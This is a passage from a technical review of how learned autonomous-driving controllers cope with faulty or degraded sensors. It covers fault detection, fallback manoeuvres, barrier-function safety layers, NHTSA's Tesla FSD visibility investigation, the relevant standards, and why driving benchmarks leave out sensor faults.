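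The lidar network's variance also reacts more strongly to damage than the camera network's. When both sensors were damaged, the lidar's weight fell sharply and the camera's rose, even though the camera was also unreliable. This resembles the overconfident sensor in the example above, except that here the two networks' variances measure the same damage on different scales.

Complete sensor loss makes the variance high everywhere, so the policy can no longer tell which regions are reliable. The researchers suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback for this case.

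The driving tests used the same 13 kinds of fault as training, though on new routes and sometimes at greater severity. The test of the weighting also used random and oval damage patterns that matched none of the training faults, but it measured only waypoint error. All the results come from CARLA, and the researchers caution that real faults may differ in texture and in how they change over time.

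### PriorEye: pictures that mud cannot cover

The methods so far try to extract more information from the car's own sensors. *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) adds stored street-level photographs of the route ahead. If snow covers the camera, an old photograph may still show a stop sign.

Before driving, the system collects Google Street View images every 5 metres along each lane and converts them to compact numerical descriptions. The data for 6.5 square kilometres takes up 939 megabytes. On the road, the system uses the car's location and intended turn to retrieve 20 descriptions, which cover about the next 100 metres.

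Street photographs can be out of date or come from the wrong place. The planner therefore also has a set of learned default values that do not depend on the location, and it can shift its attention to these when the photographs do not fit. A gate then controls how much of the result to add to the planner's own information:

new state = current state + gate × retrieved information

Yeon and colleagues tested this with the planner GTRS-Dense on a hard set of scenes from NAVSIM, the benchmark based on recorded driving. They laid real images of dirt and frost over the camera pictures and scored the planner on a combination of safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.

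| Camera condition | Without PriorEye | With PriorEye | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 | 5.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 | 5.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 | 5.6 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 | 11.8 |

The researchers trained both versions with the planner's usual method, without adding this kind of damage, so the photographs helped with faults neither version had seen in training. But much of the gain also appeared with a clean camera. The photographs helped no more under frost than in normal conditions, and only heavy mud made them much more useful.

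The higher score also does not mean safer driving in every respect. In the benchmark's second stage, which tests the planner from slightly shifted positions, PriorEye raised this planner's progress score from 68.8 to 77.1 with clean cameras but lowered its collision-avoidance score from 91.2 to 89.5. Collision avoidance also got worse for two of the other three planners. An old photograph can show a crossing but not the pedestrian who is on it now, so if mud hides that pedestrian from the camera, the planner still has no information about them.

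PriorEye also introduces a new dependency, because it requires the car's location. When the researchers supplied photographs from a place 500 metres away, the score fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still slightly above the planner without PriorEye. In a version without the learned default values, it fell from 47.9 to 38.5. The cameras were clean in this test, so it does not show what would happen if the car lost its location and its view of the road together. PriorEye added only 9.3 milliseconds of computing time per plan.

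### Frozen and delayed images

Liu and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Tao and colleagues, and Yeon and colleagues did not test their methods on frozen or delayed camera images, and the methods would probably handle them poorly. Sensor dropout training helps only if other software detects that the image has frozen and switches the camera off. VG-SAF estimates reliability from a single frame, and a frozen frame is as sharp as any other, so the camera would probably keep its full weight. PriorEye's photographs might conflict with the old image on the shape of the road, but not on the traffic.

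The replaced images that Khan and colleagues used in training are the closest to a frozen camera, because they were also sharp pictures from the wrong moment. But a picture from a different part of the drive will often conflict with the depth map, while an image frozen half a second ago nearly matches it. Training on images frozen for different lengths of time would show whether a network can learn to detect the smaller mismatch before the car has travelled too far.

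## How can a vehicle detect a bad input, and what should it do next?

A vehicle can check each reading against fixed limits, a prediction or another sensor, or it can measure how uncertain its own network is. These checks catch most sudden, large faults but are much weaker against slow drift and conditions that blind several sensors at once. After detecting a fault, the vehicle can carry on without the sensor, slow down, switch to a simpler controller, hand over to a driver or stop. Each response takes time, and in the crashes behind a current US investigation of Tesla, warnings came very late or not at all.

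### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest checks use limits that follow from physics. A gap cannot be negative, and a timestamp should not be more than a few tenths of a second old. If two cars drive towards each other at 25 m/s each, the gap shrinks by 5 metres every 0.1 seconds, so a much faster change is suspicious. But a correct reading can also jump suddenly, as when another car cuts in and the measured gap drops from 60 metres to 15.

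A vehicle can detect a frozen sensor by comparing each reading with the one before it. Suppose a distance sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and rounds its readings to the nearest centimetre. At a constant gap, three consecutive readings from a working sensor match about once in 27,000 times. Camera images also contain noise, so two frames from a working camera are almost never identical in every pixel, even when the vehicle is stopped at a red light.

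A more sensitive check compares each reading with a prediction. Engineers call the difference the residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

If the last measured gap was 30 metres and the gap is shrinking at 2 m/s, the prediction for 0.1 seconds later is 29.8 metres. A reading of 34.8 metres leaves a residual of 5 metres. If residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, this one is ten times the typical size, so the car can reject the reading.

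Slow drift passes this test. A sensor that drifts by 1 centimetre per second adds only 1 millimetre of error between checks, but after ten minutes it is wrong by 6 metres. A frozen sensor can pass too. In the earlier example, the readings froze at a gap of 27 metres and a relative speed of zero just as the car ahead braked. The predicted gap was therefore also 27 metres, so the residual stayed at zero until the crash.

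### Comparing sensors with each other

A second sensor that measures the same quantity can expose drift, because the two readings slowly move apart. With only two sensors, though, the car cannot determine which one is wrong.

*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) finds the faulty sensor with several Kalman filters, each of which ignores different sensors. Suppose a vehicle has position receivers A and B and some other sensors. Filter 1 ignores A, filter 2 ignores B, and filter 3 ignores both. A fault in A distorts only filter 2. If filters 1 and 2 disagree by more than a set amount, at least one of them must differ from filter 3 by at least half that amount, and the method discards that filter.

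The number of filters grows quickly, from three for two possible faults to 55 for ten. Filter 3 also needs enough information to work without A or B.

Extra sensors help less if the same event disables them all. If each of two cameras fails on one drive in 1,000, independently of the other, both fail on one drive in a million. But if low sun blinds both on one drive in 2,000, a third camera facing the same way makes little difference. *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites experience from nuclear power, where adding identical components could not make failure rates extremely low and operators also needed components of different designs.

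### Letting the least uncertain network steer

These checks require engineers to specify what a healthy reading looks like, which is difficult for a camera image. In *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead used the driving networks' own uncertainty. They built three end-to-end policies for a one-fifth-scale car, one using GPS data, one using the left camera and one using the right. Each policy learned from 100 laps of an oval track driven by a conventional controller.

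Each network outputs a steering command û and a variance σ², which is its estimate of its own squared error. During training, the penalty for each example is:

penalty = (expert's command − û)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A large variance reduces the first term but increases the second. The penalty is smallest when σ² equals the actual squared error, so the network learns to output a high variance in situations where it tends to be wrong.

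The variance that each network reports with its command covers only situations like those in training. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the car runs each network ten times on the same input, randomly switching off different units each time. The ten commands tend to be similar for a familiar input and vary widely for an unfamiliar one. The total uncertainty is the variance of the ten commands plus the average of the ten reported variances.

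The vehicle follows the steering command from the network with the lowest total uncertainty, and it repeats this choice twenty times a second. Lee and colleagues rejected averaging the commands because if one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average would send the vehicle straight into it.

Without faults, each network could drive alone until the battery ran out. The researchers then made the GPS position jump to places outside the track, or drew grey bars across the camera images. When each network drove alone with its own input corrupted, it soon crashed in all ten of its runs. The three networks together completed 51 laps without a crash, 18 of them with noise. The table shows how often each network steered.

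| Network | No noise | GPS noise | Left camera noise | Noise in both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 73.4% | 22.7% | 72.5% | 83.6% |
| Left camera | 13.9% | 42.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Right camera | 12.7% | 34.6% | 17.5% | 8.3% |

These results come from real driving, and the difference from the single networks is large, but the faults were fairly easy to handle. A simple range check would also have caught a GPS position outside the track, and at least one input always kept working. The GPS network did most of the steering, so losing the cameras changed little.

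GPS noise raised the uncertainty of the network that used GPS by orders of magnitude, while image noise only doubled the uncertainty of the left camera network. The left camera network still steered the vehicle 10% of the time when its images were noisy. Because the noise was intermittent, it is unclear how many of its steering commands in that period were based on a damaged image.

The method detects inputs that look unfamiliar, so it might miss a frozen image from the same track, or a GPS position that is wrong by half a metre but still on the track. Lee and colleagues tested neither. VG-SAF would probably miss a frozen frame for the same reason.

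### False alarms and late alarms

A detector that makes 10 checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If a healthy sensor sets off a false alarm in 1 of 100,000 checks, the car has 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about one every three hours. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would have 360,000 false alarms a day. If the cars respond by braking hard, some of these false alarms could cause rear-end collisions.

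A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. In the residual example, a threshold of 2.2 metres gives roughly the rate above if the noise follows a normal distribution. Raising it to 2.7 metres makes false alarms more than 100 times rarer, but the check then misses more errors of 2 to 3 metres. The actual reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller, because sensor errors tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

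The car can also wait to see whether the alarm persists. Waiting 0.3 seconds filters out a single stray reading, but at 25 m/s the car travels 7.5 metres in that time. In the earlier car-following example, the follower had 1.08 seconds to start braking, so the wait would take more than a quarter of that time. Waiting does not filter out longer false alarms, such as those from a reflection that stays in view for several seconds.

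### Carrying on, slowing down or stopping

The mildest response is to stop using the faulty sensor and keep driving. This requires a controller prepared for the loss, for example by sensor dropout training.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) gives an example policy for driverless vehicles. The vehicle may keep driving in a degraded mode if a camera, lidar or radar fails, or if a sensor is dirty or misaligned. It must stop if network delay is excessive or if the steering or brakes fail.

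A car can compensate for a shorter view by slowing down. Suppose it needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It can stop for a stationary obstacle detected 60 metres away only if it is driving at 24 m/s or less. If fog cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, the limit is 16 m/s, or about 58 km/h. The car can make this adjustment only if it detects that its view has shortened. Some planners also place imaginary obstacles in the area that a failed sensor covered, so that the car drives as if something were there.

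A simpler controller can take over if it does not need the failed input, as when a car falls back from CACC to ACC after losing its radio link. However, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* that many methods assume the car detects a fault instantly. Real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, so the car may react late or flip back and forth between controllers. Requiring a longer run of good readings before switching back would reduce the flipping.

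Handing over to a driver requires someone who is awake and paying attention, and who has time to understand the situation. A remote driver could help a car with no one at the wheel, but only while the radio link works.

The last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping, ideally on the hard shoulder, and leaves the car in a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that this condition is not necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may still be higher than people would normally accept. A car stopped in a motorway lane is an example. *Automated vehicles* adds that, after the manoeuvre, the car depends on its own sensors to decide whether it can set off again.

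Stopping without any view of the road is also difficult. Zheng and colleagues describe a "Blind Safe Stop" system that uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 25 m/s needs 78 metres to stop. If its heading is wrong by 1 degree, it stops about 1.4 metres to one side, which is enough to leave a typical lane.

In some states, no command can prevent a crash. Zheng and colleagues call these states the "inevitable failure set". They found that most methods respond to a sensor fault only after it has happened. A vehicle can instead drive so that it could still stop safely if a sensor failed in the next moment, which usually means keeping a larger gap.

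### Safety cages and barrier functions

A safety cage is a software layer that checks each command from a learned controller before it reaches the car. It can correct an unsafe command, as *ShieldNN* (2020) does for neural controllers, or hand control to a backup when the safety margin becomes too small.

Many cages use a control barrier function, a formula B that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. At each step, the cage picks the command closest to the network's own that satisfies:

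B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × B(current state)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the margin may shrink. If B starts positive and every step satisfies the rule, B never becomes negative.

For car following, B could be the amount by which the gap exceeds 2 metres plus one second of travel. At 25 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, B is 3 metres. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 22 m/s, the cage checks every 0.1 seconds and γ is 0.05. B may then shrink by at most 0.15 metres before the next check. In that time, the closing speed shortens the gap by 0.3 metres, and each 1 m/s² of braking lowers the required gap by 0.1 metres, so the car must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. If the network commands no braking, the cage applies 1.5 m/s², but it leaves a braking command of 2 m/s² unchanged.

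The guarantee fails if no available command satisfies the rule. With a closing speed of 12 m/s and no margin left, the car would have to brake at 12 m/s², more than ordinary cars can manage. Backup barrier functions avoid this by keeping the car in states from which a fixed manoeuvre, such as full braking, is known to work, so the car drives more cautiously.

The guarantee also fails if the inputs are wrong. If the distance sensor in the example reads 5 metres too long, the true gap is 25 metres and the true margin is −2 metres. The cage still calculates a margin of 3 metres and permits the same gentle braking. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that ordinary barrier functions implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings.

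Zheng and colleagues describe a newer method, ATOM-CBF, that widens the safety margin as the perception network becomes less certain. This avoids an abrupt switch, but the margin is too small if the network's output is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low. They also warn that a safety cage can hide a policy's mistakes, so that the policy never learns to avoid them.

### A barrier function built for faulty sensors

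Zhang, Niu and colleagues designed their barrier function for sensors that may be wrong. It starts from a list of possible fault patterns, each a set of sensors that might fail together. Since the actual pattern is unknown, the cage searches for a command that is safe under all of them, using the estimate from each pattern's matching filter. If no such command exists, it compares the filters as described above and discards patterns until one does.

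Zhang and colleagues prove that the vehicle then stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a chosen risk such as 0.01. The corrupted readings can take any value, so the proof covers bias, drift and frozen readings. The result is much stronger than the earlier proofs, which require the error to stay below a small limit.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The actual fault is on the list.
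- The vehicle moves as its mathematical model predicts.
- The other sensors can still track the vehicle after the method ignores any two of the listed patterns.
- The filters' errors stay within known limits with probability at least 1 − ε.
- A safe command exists whenever the remaining estimates roughly agree.

The barrier function is a neural network, and the proof requires its training error to be exactly zero on an ever finer grid of states. In the test, the researchers trained it on a grid of 32,768 points and the error only fell towards zero, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover the trained network.

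They tested it on a simulated robot in CARLA that had to stay on the road and avoid a pedestrian while one of its position readings was false. The robot kept clear of the pedestrian, while a barrier function trained without faults led to a collision. But the pedestrian stood still, and the researchers had built the pedestrian's position into the safety rule. The faults affected only the robot's readings of its own position. The test does not address the more pressing problem for a driving policy, which is a camera that does not show the pedestrian at all.

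### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating how it performs in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, file EA26002. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall.

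NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a suspected defect in which FSD fails to detect when visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver appropriately. The file covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla started to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect degraded camera vision. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In those crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. AutoVLA similarly planned to keep driving when dirt hid a hazard.

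Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla claimed that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

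NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 detailed requests. The agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage. It also asks for the detector's false alarms and missed detections, and whether changes made to reduce unnecessary braking caused the detector to miss more real problems. Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

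Tesla's manuals require drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel, as Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in a message to the company. The July letter quotes bolder public statements from Tesla, which posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and from its chief executive, Elon Musk, who posted that it "can operate in all conditions". Little of Tesla's technical case is public, partly because the company has asked NHTSA to keep crash data confidential, as in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

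The nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage, which would help, but it also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. The agency's documents do not show how much of the driving software was learned at the time of each crash, so the case is stronger evidence about late fault detection than about learned controllers.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them, including the one on the radar document, to 23 September. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

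### What the rules require

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard that malfunctioning electronics could cause by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can control it. They also estimate how long a fault would take to cause a hazardous event if nothing intervened. The vehicle has to detect the fault and respond within that time. In the example with the frozen distance sensor, the car has to start braking within 1.08 seconds.

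ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun blinding a working camera. It requires manufacturers to look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Learned controllers fit this division badly. A broken camera falls under ISO 26262, but a network that then steers off the road may be working exactly as trained. Engineers can trace a requirement such as "slow down when the image is dark" to particular lines of conventional software, but not to particular weights among a network's millions. The triggering conditions are also hard to list, since a fault may be harmless when following a vehicle and dangerous when overtaking. Retraining the network can change these conditions, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

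UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorway-type roads with a driver ready to take over. The system must check itself for failures. If it cannot continue, it asks the driver to take over, and if the driver does not respond, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre at least 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it can start the manoeuvre immediately. At 25 m/s, a car travels 250 metres in 10 seconds, so a learned controller would have to drive that far with its remaining inputs.

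In June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for self-driving vehicles with no supervising driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries, among others. A parallel global technical regulation requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Both rely more on a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and on monitoring after vehicles go on sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

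This approach suits learned controllers better, because a manufacturer can use fault-injection results as evidence without tracing each behaviour to a line of code. But it lets the manufacturer choose many of the faults and tests, and the assessor has to judge whether those choices are adequate. Draft guidance covers how vehicles should perform in failure situations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, end-to-end systems were still on the UN working group's agenda after the rules had passed.

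The two ISO standards and Regulation 157 are less specific about lost radio links. ISO 26262 lists lost, delayed and corrupted data among the faults to consider when parts of a vehicle's own system communicate. A message from another manufacturer's car is harder to cover, because the receiving car's maker controls neither the sender nor the radio channel. None of the three documents specifies how many messages a platoon may lose or how far apart its cars must then drive.

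## How large is the gap in the research, and what explains it?

The gap is smaller than it was in 2019 but still large. Researchers have since tested many driving policies with noisy or damaged images, but the main driving benchmarks are still designed for sensors that work properly. Few studies cover frozen cameras or long radio interruptions. The best-supported explanations are the resources that closed-loop tests require and the design of the benchmarks.

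### What the 2019 survey claimed

Kuutti and colleagues published their survey online in December 2019 and in a journal in 2021. In the conclusion, they described "a significant gap in the literature for investigation of fault tolerant systems". They called for research into how learned controllers deal with communication failures, incorrect sensor inputs, noise and sensor failure.

The passage is three sentences long and cites no studies. The survey's table of research challenges does not include fault tolerance. Its six entries are computation, network architecture, goal specification, generalisation, verification and validation, and safety. The safety entry lists adversarial attacks as a problem and robustness to perturbations as a possible solution, but does not mention failed sensors or lost messages.

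The claim was therefore based on expert judgement rather than a count of papers. Nobody appears to have published a count of papers on fault tolerance in learned driving yet, so the gap can't be quantified.

The survey contains some indirect support for the claim. One of its tables lists the strengths and weaknesses of 11 systems that control both steering and speed. The table lists robustness to noise as a strength of one system and does not mention sensor failure for any of them.

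### Little systematic work, but not none

The claim of a gap was wrong if it meant that no work existed. Sensor dropout training dates from 2017, AVFI and the openpilot study from 2018, and DriveFI from 2019. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a 2016 design for injecting sensor faults into virtual tests of driver-assistance systems. *Exploring applications of deep reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving systems* (Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues, 2019) described sensor dropout training as a way to cope with partial sensor failure, eleven months before the survey by Kuutti and colleagues appeared.

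The claim is much better supported if it meant that there was little systematic work on learned controllers. The openpilot study and DriveFI tested systems in which conventional software handled most of the control, and the research on lost radio messages used hand-designed controllers. Of the few studies of learned policies, one used a racing simulator without traffic, another a simulated town and a third a one-fifth-scale car. Each tested different faults and used different measures, so their results were not comparable.

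Jha and colleagues, who specialise in fault injection, made a similar judgement in 2019, writing that the end-to-end assessment of autonomous vehicles under accidental faults was "largely unexplored". They had a reason to stress the gap because they were presenting a new tool for that purpose, but they also knew the earlier work well, having built AVFI themselves.

### Perception research has shared tests

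Research on perception developed differently. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, March 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test for networks that name the main object in a photograph. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, frost and pixelation, to a standard set of test images at five severities each, producing 75 damaged versions of the set.

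For each kind of damage, the benchmark compares a network with AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

The final score averages a network's error relative to AlexNet's over the 15 kinds of damage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. On clean images, its error rate was 23.9%, which is 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Much of the progress on clean images had therefore not carried over to damaged ones.

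ImageNet-C also has a rule that networks should not train on the damage used in the test, and that researchers should state clearly whether theirs did. A good score then suggests that a network can cope with unfamiliar damage. Driving research has no such shared rule. VG-SAF, for example, trained on the same 13 kinds of fault it later faced in its driving tests.

Several benchmarks have since applied this approach to vehicle perception software. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents RoboBEV, which tests networks that build a top-down map from camera images. *Robo3D* (2023) does the same for networks that interpret 3D data. 3D-Corruptions-AD, which Possenti and colleagues describe in their review, tests object detectors with damaged camera and lidar data. MultiCorrupt tests detectors that combine data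 from the two sensors.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Damage | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Naming the object in a photograph | Noise, blur, weather, digital defects | 15 kinds at 5 severities |
| RoboBEV | Object detection, mapping, depth and occupied space | Light, weather, blur, reduced colour, lost cameras and frames | 8 kinds at 3 severities; 866,736 images; 33 networks |
| Robo3D | Detecting objects and labelling points in 3D data | Severe weather, external disturbances, internal sensor failure | 8 kinds |
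| 3D-Corruptions-AD | Detecting objects in 3D | Weather, sensor noise, misaligned sensors | 27 kinds |

RoboBEV comes closest to testing the faults that matter for driving. At its three severity levels, it removes two, four or five of the car's six cameras, or drops each frame with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. For networks that also use lidar, it tests the loss of a whole sensor. It replaces the image from a lost camera with zeros.

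Xie and colleagues simulated only a partial loss of the lidar, keeping the laser points within 45 degrees of straight ahead, because networks trained with both sensors did so badly without any lidar data. They also chose the severities of the other faults so that performance would not collapse completely. These choices make it easier to rank the networks, but they leave out some of the faults that a driving controller most needs to handle.

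All four benchmarks score what a network recognises rather than how a car drives. RoboDriveBench, the test set Liao and colleagues used, comes closer to measuring driving because it scores planned paths, but it is still an open-loop test.

Research on indoor robots shows that a shared test of damaged inputs can be run while the robot moves. *NavTrust* (2026) applies eight kinds of camera damage, plus depth-sensor faults, to robots navigating simulated buildings. It simulates the effect of vibration and wheel slip on the image, but not on the robot's movement.

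### Driving benchmarks keep the sensors healthy

Bench2Drive, NAVSIM and Fail2Drive, three current benchmarks for driving policies, vary the traffic, the surroundings or the car's starting position, but none includes sensor failures.

| Benchmark | Test | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | Closed-loop, 220 simulated routes of about 150 m | Merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs |
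| NAVSIM | Planned paths on real recordings, partly with synthetic follow-up views | Complex traffic and shifted positions |
| Fail2Drive | Closed-loop, 200 simulated routes averaging 219 m | Unfamiliar obstacles, animals, layouts and required behaviour |

Bench2Drive's standard routes include no sensor loss, and the nearest thing to a sensor fault in the benchmark is weather. Bench2Drive's official training data covers 23 weather conditions, 44 types of scenario and 12 towns, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The benchmark would suit tests of sensor loss well because its simulated car has six cameras, five radars and a lidar.

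NAVSIM's harder subsets don't include sensor faults either. According to *SUPER-AD* (2025), one subset collects difficult traffic situations and another follows a US government list of typical crash scenarios. *SV-WAM* (2026) describes a second test stage with synthetic images of places the car might reach after leaving the human driver's path. This stage covers the compounding errors that a sensor fault can start, but not the fault itself. To test PriorEye with mud and frost on the lens, Yeon and colleagues had to add these effects to NAVSIM themselves.

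*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs each route that has an unfamiliar element with one at the same place without it. The average success rate of seven learned policies was 22.8% lower on the changed routes. One of Fail2Drive's four categories is called "robustness", but it tests whether a policy ignores irrelevant objects, such as roadworks in another lane. A policy can therefore score well for robustness without ever receiving a damaged image.

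These benchmarks still give some hints about sensor loss. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes how TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, passed roadworks by moving into the oncoming lane. While the traffic cones were visible in the camera image, the policy planned to return to its own lane. Once the cones had left the image, it planned to stay in the oncoming lane, although the lidar still detected them. A policy that relies this heavily on its camera would probably do badly without it, even with a working lidar.

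Without a shared fault test, researchers also struggle to compare their methods. Tao and colleagues discuss four other methods for bad weather or sensor faults, but report no scores comparing them with their own method, VG-SAF. They say a fair comparison would have required matching each method's training, perception outputs and connection to the simulator.

### Cost is part of the explanation

ImageNet-C and the Kuutti survey appeared in the same year, so explaining the gap means explaining why shared fault tests spread in perception research but not in driving research.

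Closed-loop driving tests clearly take longer to run than perception tests, because the simulator has to wait for each command before it can produce the next image, while a perception test can process stored images in any order. Tao and colleagues ran 1,188 simulated drives to compare five policies, although not every policy faced every condition. If all the cars had finished their routes, they would have covered about 1,780 km. Running Bench2Drive's 220 routes with RoboBEV's eight kinds of damage at three severities would take 5,280 drives for a single policy.

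Tests on real roads cost even more. Kuutti and colleagues note that studies with several full-size vehicles have typically needed government research projects and car manufacturers to work together. This may be why most tests of lost radio messages take place in simulation. In the survey's table of 11 systems, only one had driven a full-size car.

But cost cannot fully explain the gap. Fail2Drive, by Gerstenecker and colleagues, tested seven learned policies on 200 routes with three random seeds each, or 4,200 drives. A test of sensor faults could have been about as large. Academic groups can evidently run closed-loop tests of this size, but they have used them to study unfamiliar scenes.

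### Benchmarks and assumptions about perception

The benchmarks test driving only with working sensors, which plausibly influences research, though that is harder to prove. In early 2019, Talpaert and colleagues asked for standard tests of vehicle control like those that already existed for perception. Driving research has since gained such tests, but they don't include faults. There is good evidence that developers respond to scoring rules, since the CARLA Leaderboard had to change its formula after stopping early became a winning strategy. Training a controller to handle failed cameras doesn't improve its score on a benchmark where cameras never fail, and may lower it slightly.

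Another possible explanation is that researchers expect other software to deal with faults before the data reaches the controller. Some tests build in this assumption. Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that closed-loop benchmarks based on real data evaluate only planning and assume accurate perception, so a sensor fault cannot occur in them. This explanation is conjecture, however, because nobody seems to have asked researchers why they leave faults out.

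### Separate fields and missing data

Control engineers, vision researchers and radio engineers may not read each other's work. There is a little evidence for this. AVFI came out of a workshop on dependable computer systems, while Bench2Drive appeared at a machine-learning conference, and the 41 references in the Fail2Drive paper don't include AVFI, DriveFI or RoboBEV. But that is only one reference list, and some researchers do cite work from other fields. Tao and colleagues cite ImageNet-C, Robo3D and RoboBEV in a paper about driving, and Possenti and colleagues cite both the fault-injection tools and the vision benchmarks. This explanation is mostly conjecture for now, but a study of citations across the three fields could test it.

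Data on real faults is scarce. Possenti and colleagues report that public data on difficult driving conditions mainly covers bad weather, with few examples of broken hardware, lost calibration, software errors or several faults at once. Kuutti and colleagues write that companies do not want to share data because they fear losing their competitive advantage. They were writing about driving data in general, so the idea that companies privately hold large, well-labelled records of sensor faults is only an inference.

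Researchers have also done little to validate simulated faults. Tao and colleagues state that their set of faults is not a complete model of real sensor failures, and the Munich steering network passed a test with simulated raindrops but failed with real ones. A researcher might reasonably hesitate to build a benchmark on faults that may not resemble real ones.

Scarce data and unvalidated faults limit how much any fault test can prove, but they are poor explanations for why driving benchmarks have no such tests when perception benchmarks do. ImageNet-C and RoboBEV also use artificial damage, and researchers still adopted them.

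### Does robust perception cover most of the risk?

One might object that the gap matters less than it seems. If the perception software still produces a correct picture of the road when a camera is damaged, the controller never receives a bad input. Perception tests require few resources and are already extensive, so researchers could reasonably concentrate on them and assume that good driving follows.

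The Fail2Drive results support this to some extent but also show its limits. The table gives the share of routes that three drivers completed without an infraction.

| Driver | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True data from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

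The rule-based driver hardly got worse, so correct information can be enough for a controller that uses it well. However, the researchers had adapted this driver to the new scenarios. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner, received the correct position of every obstacle, but its performance fell more than that of TransFuser++, which had to interpret sensor data. PlanT 2.0 often failed to stop when vehicles or hay bales blocked the whole road. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle blocking its way and still planned to drive on at full speed.

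Results on real recordings also suggest that perfect perception would not solve everything. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gave planners the true state of the scene on NAVSIM. The best planner scored 87.88 out of 100, while the best sensor-based policy in the comparison scored 84.00. Perception errors therefore seem to explain only a modest part of the points lost when sensors work properly. They would probably matter more with a damaged camera, which the comparison did not include.

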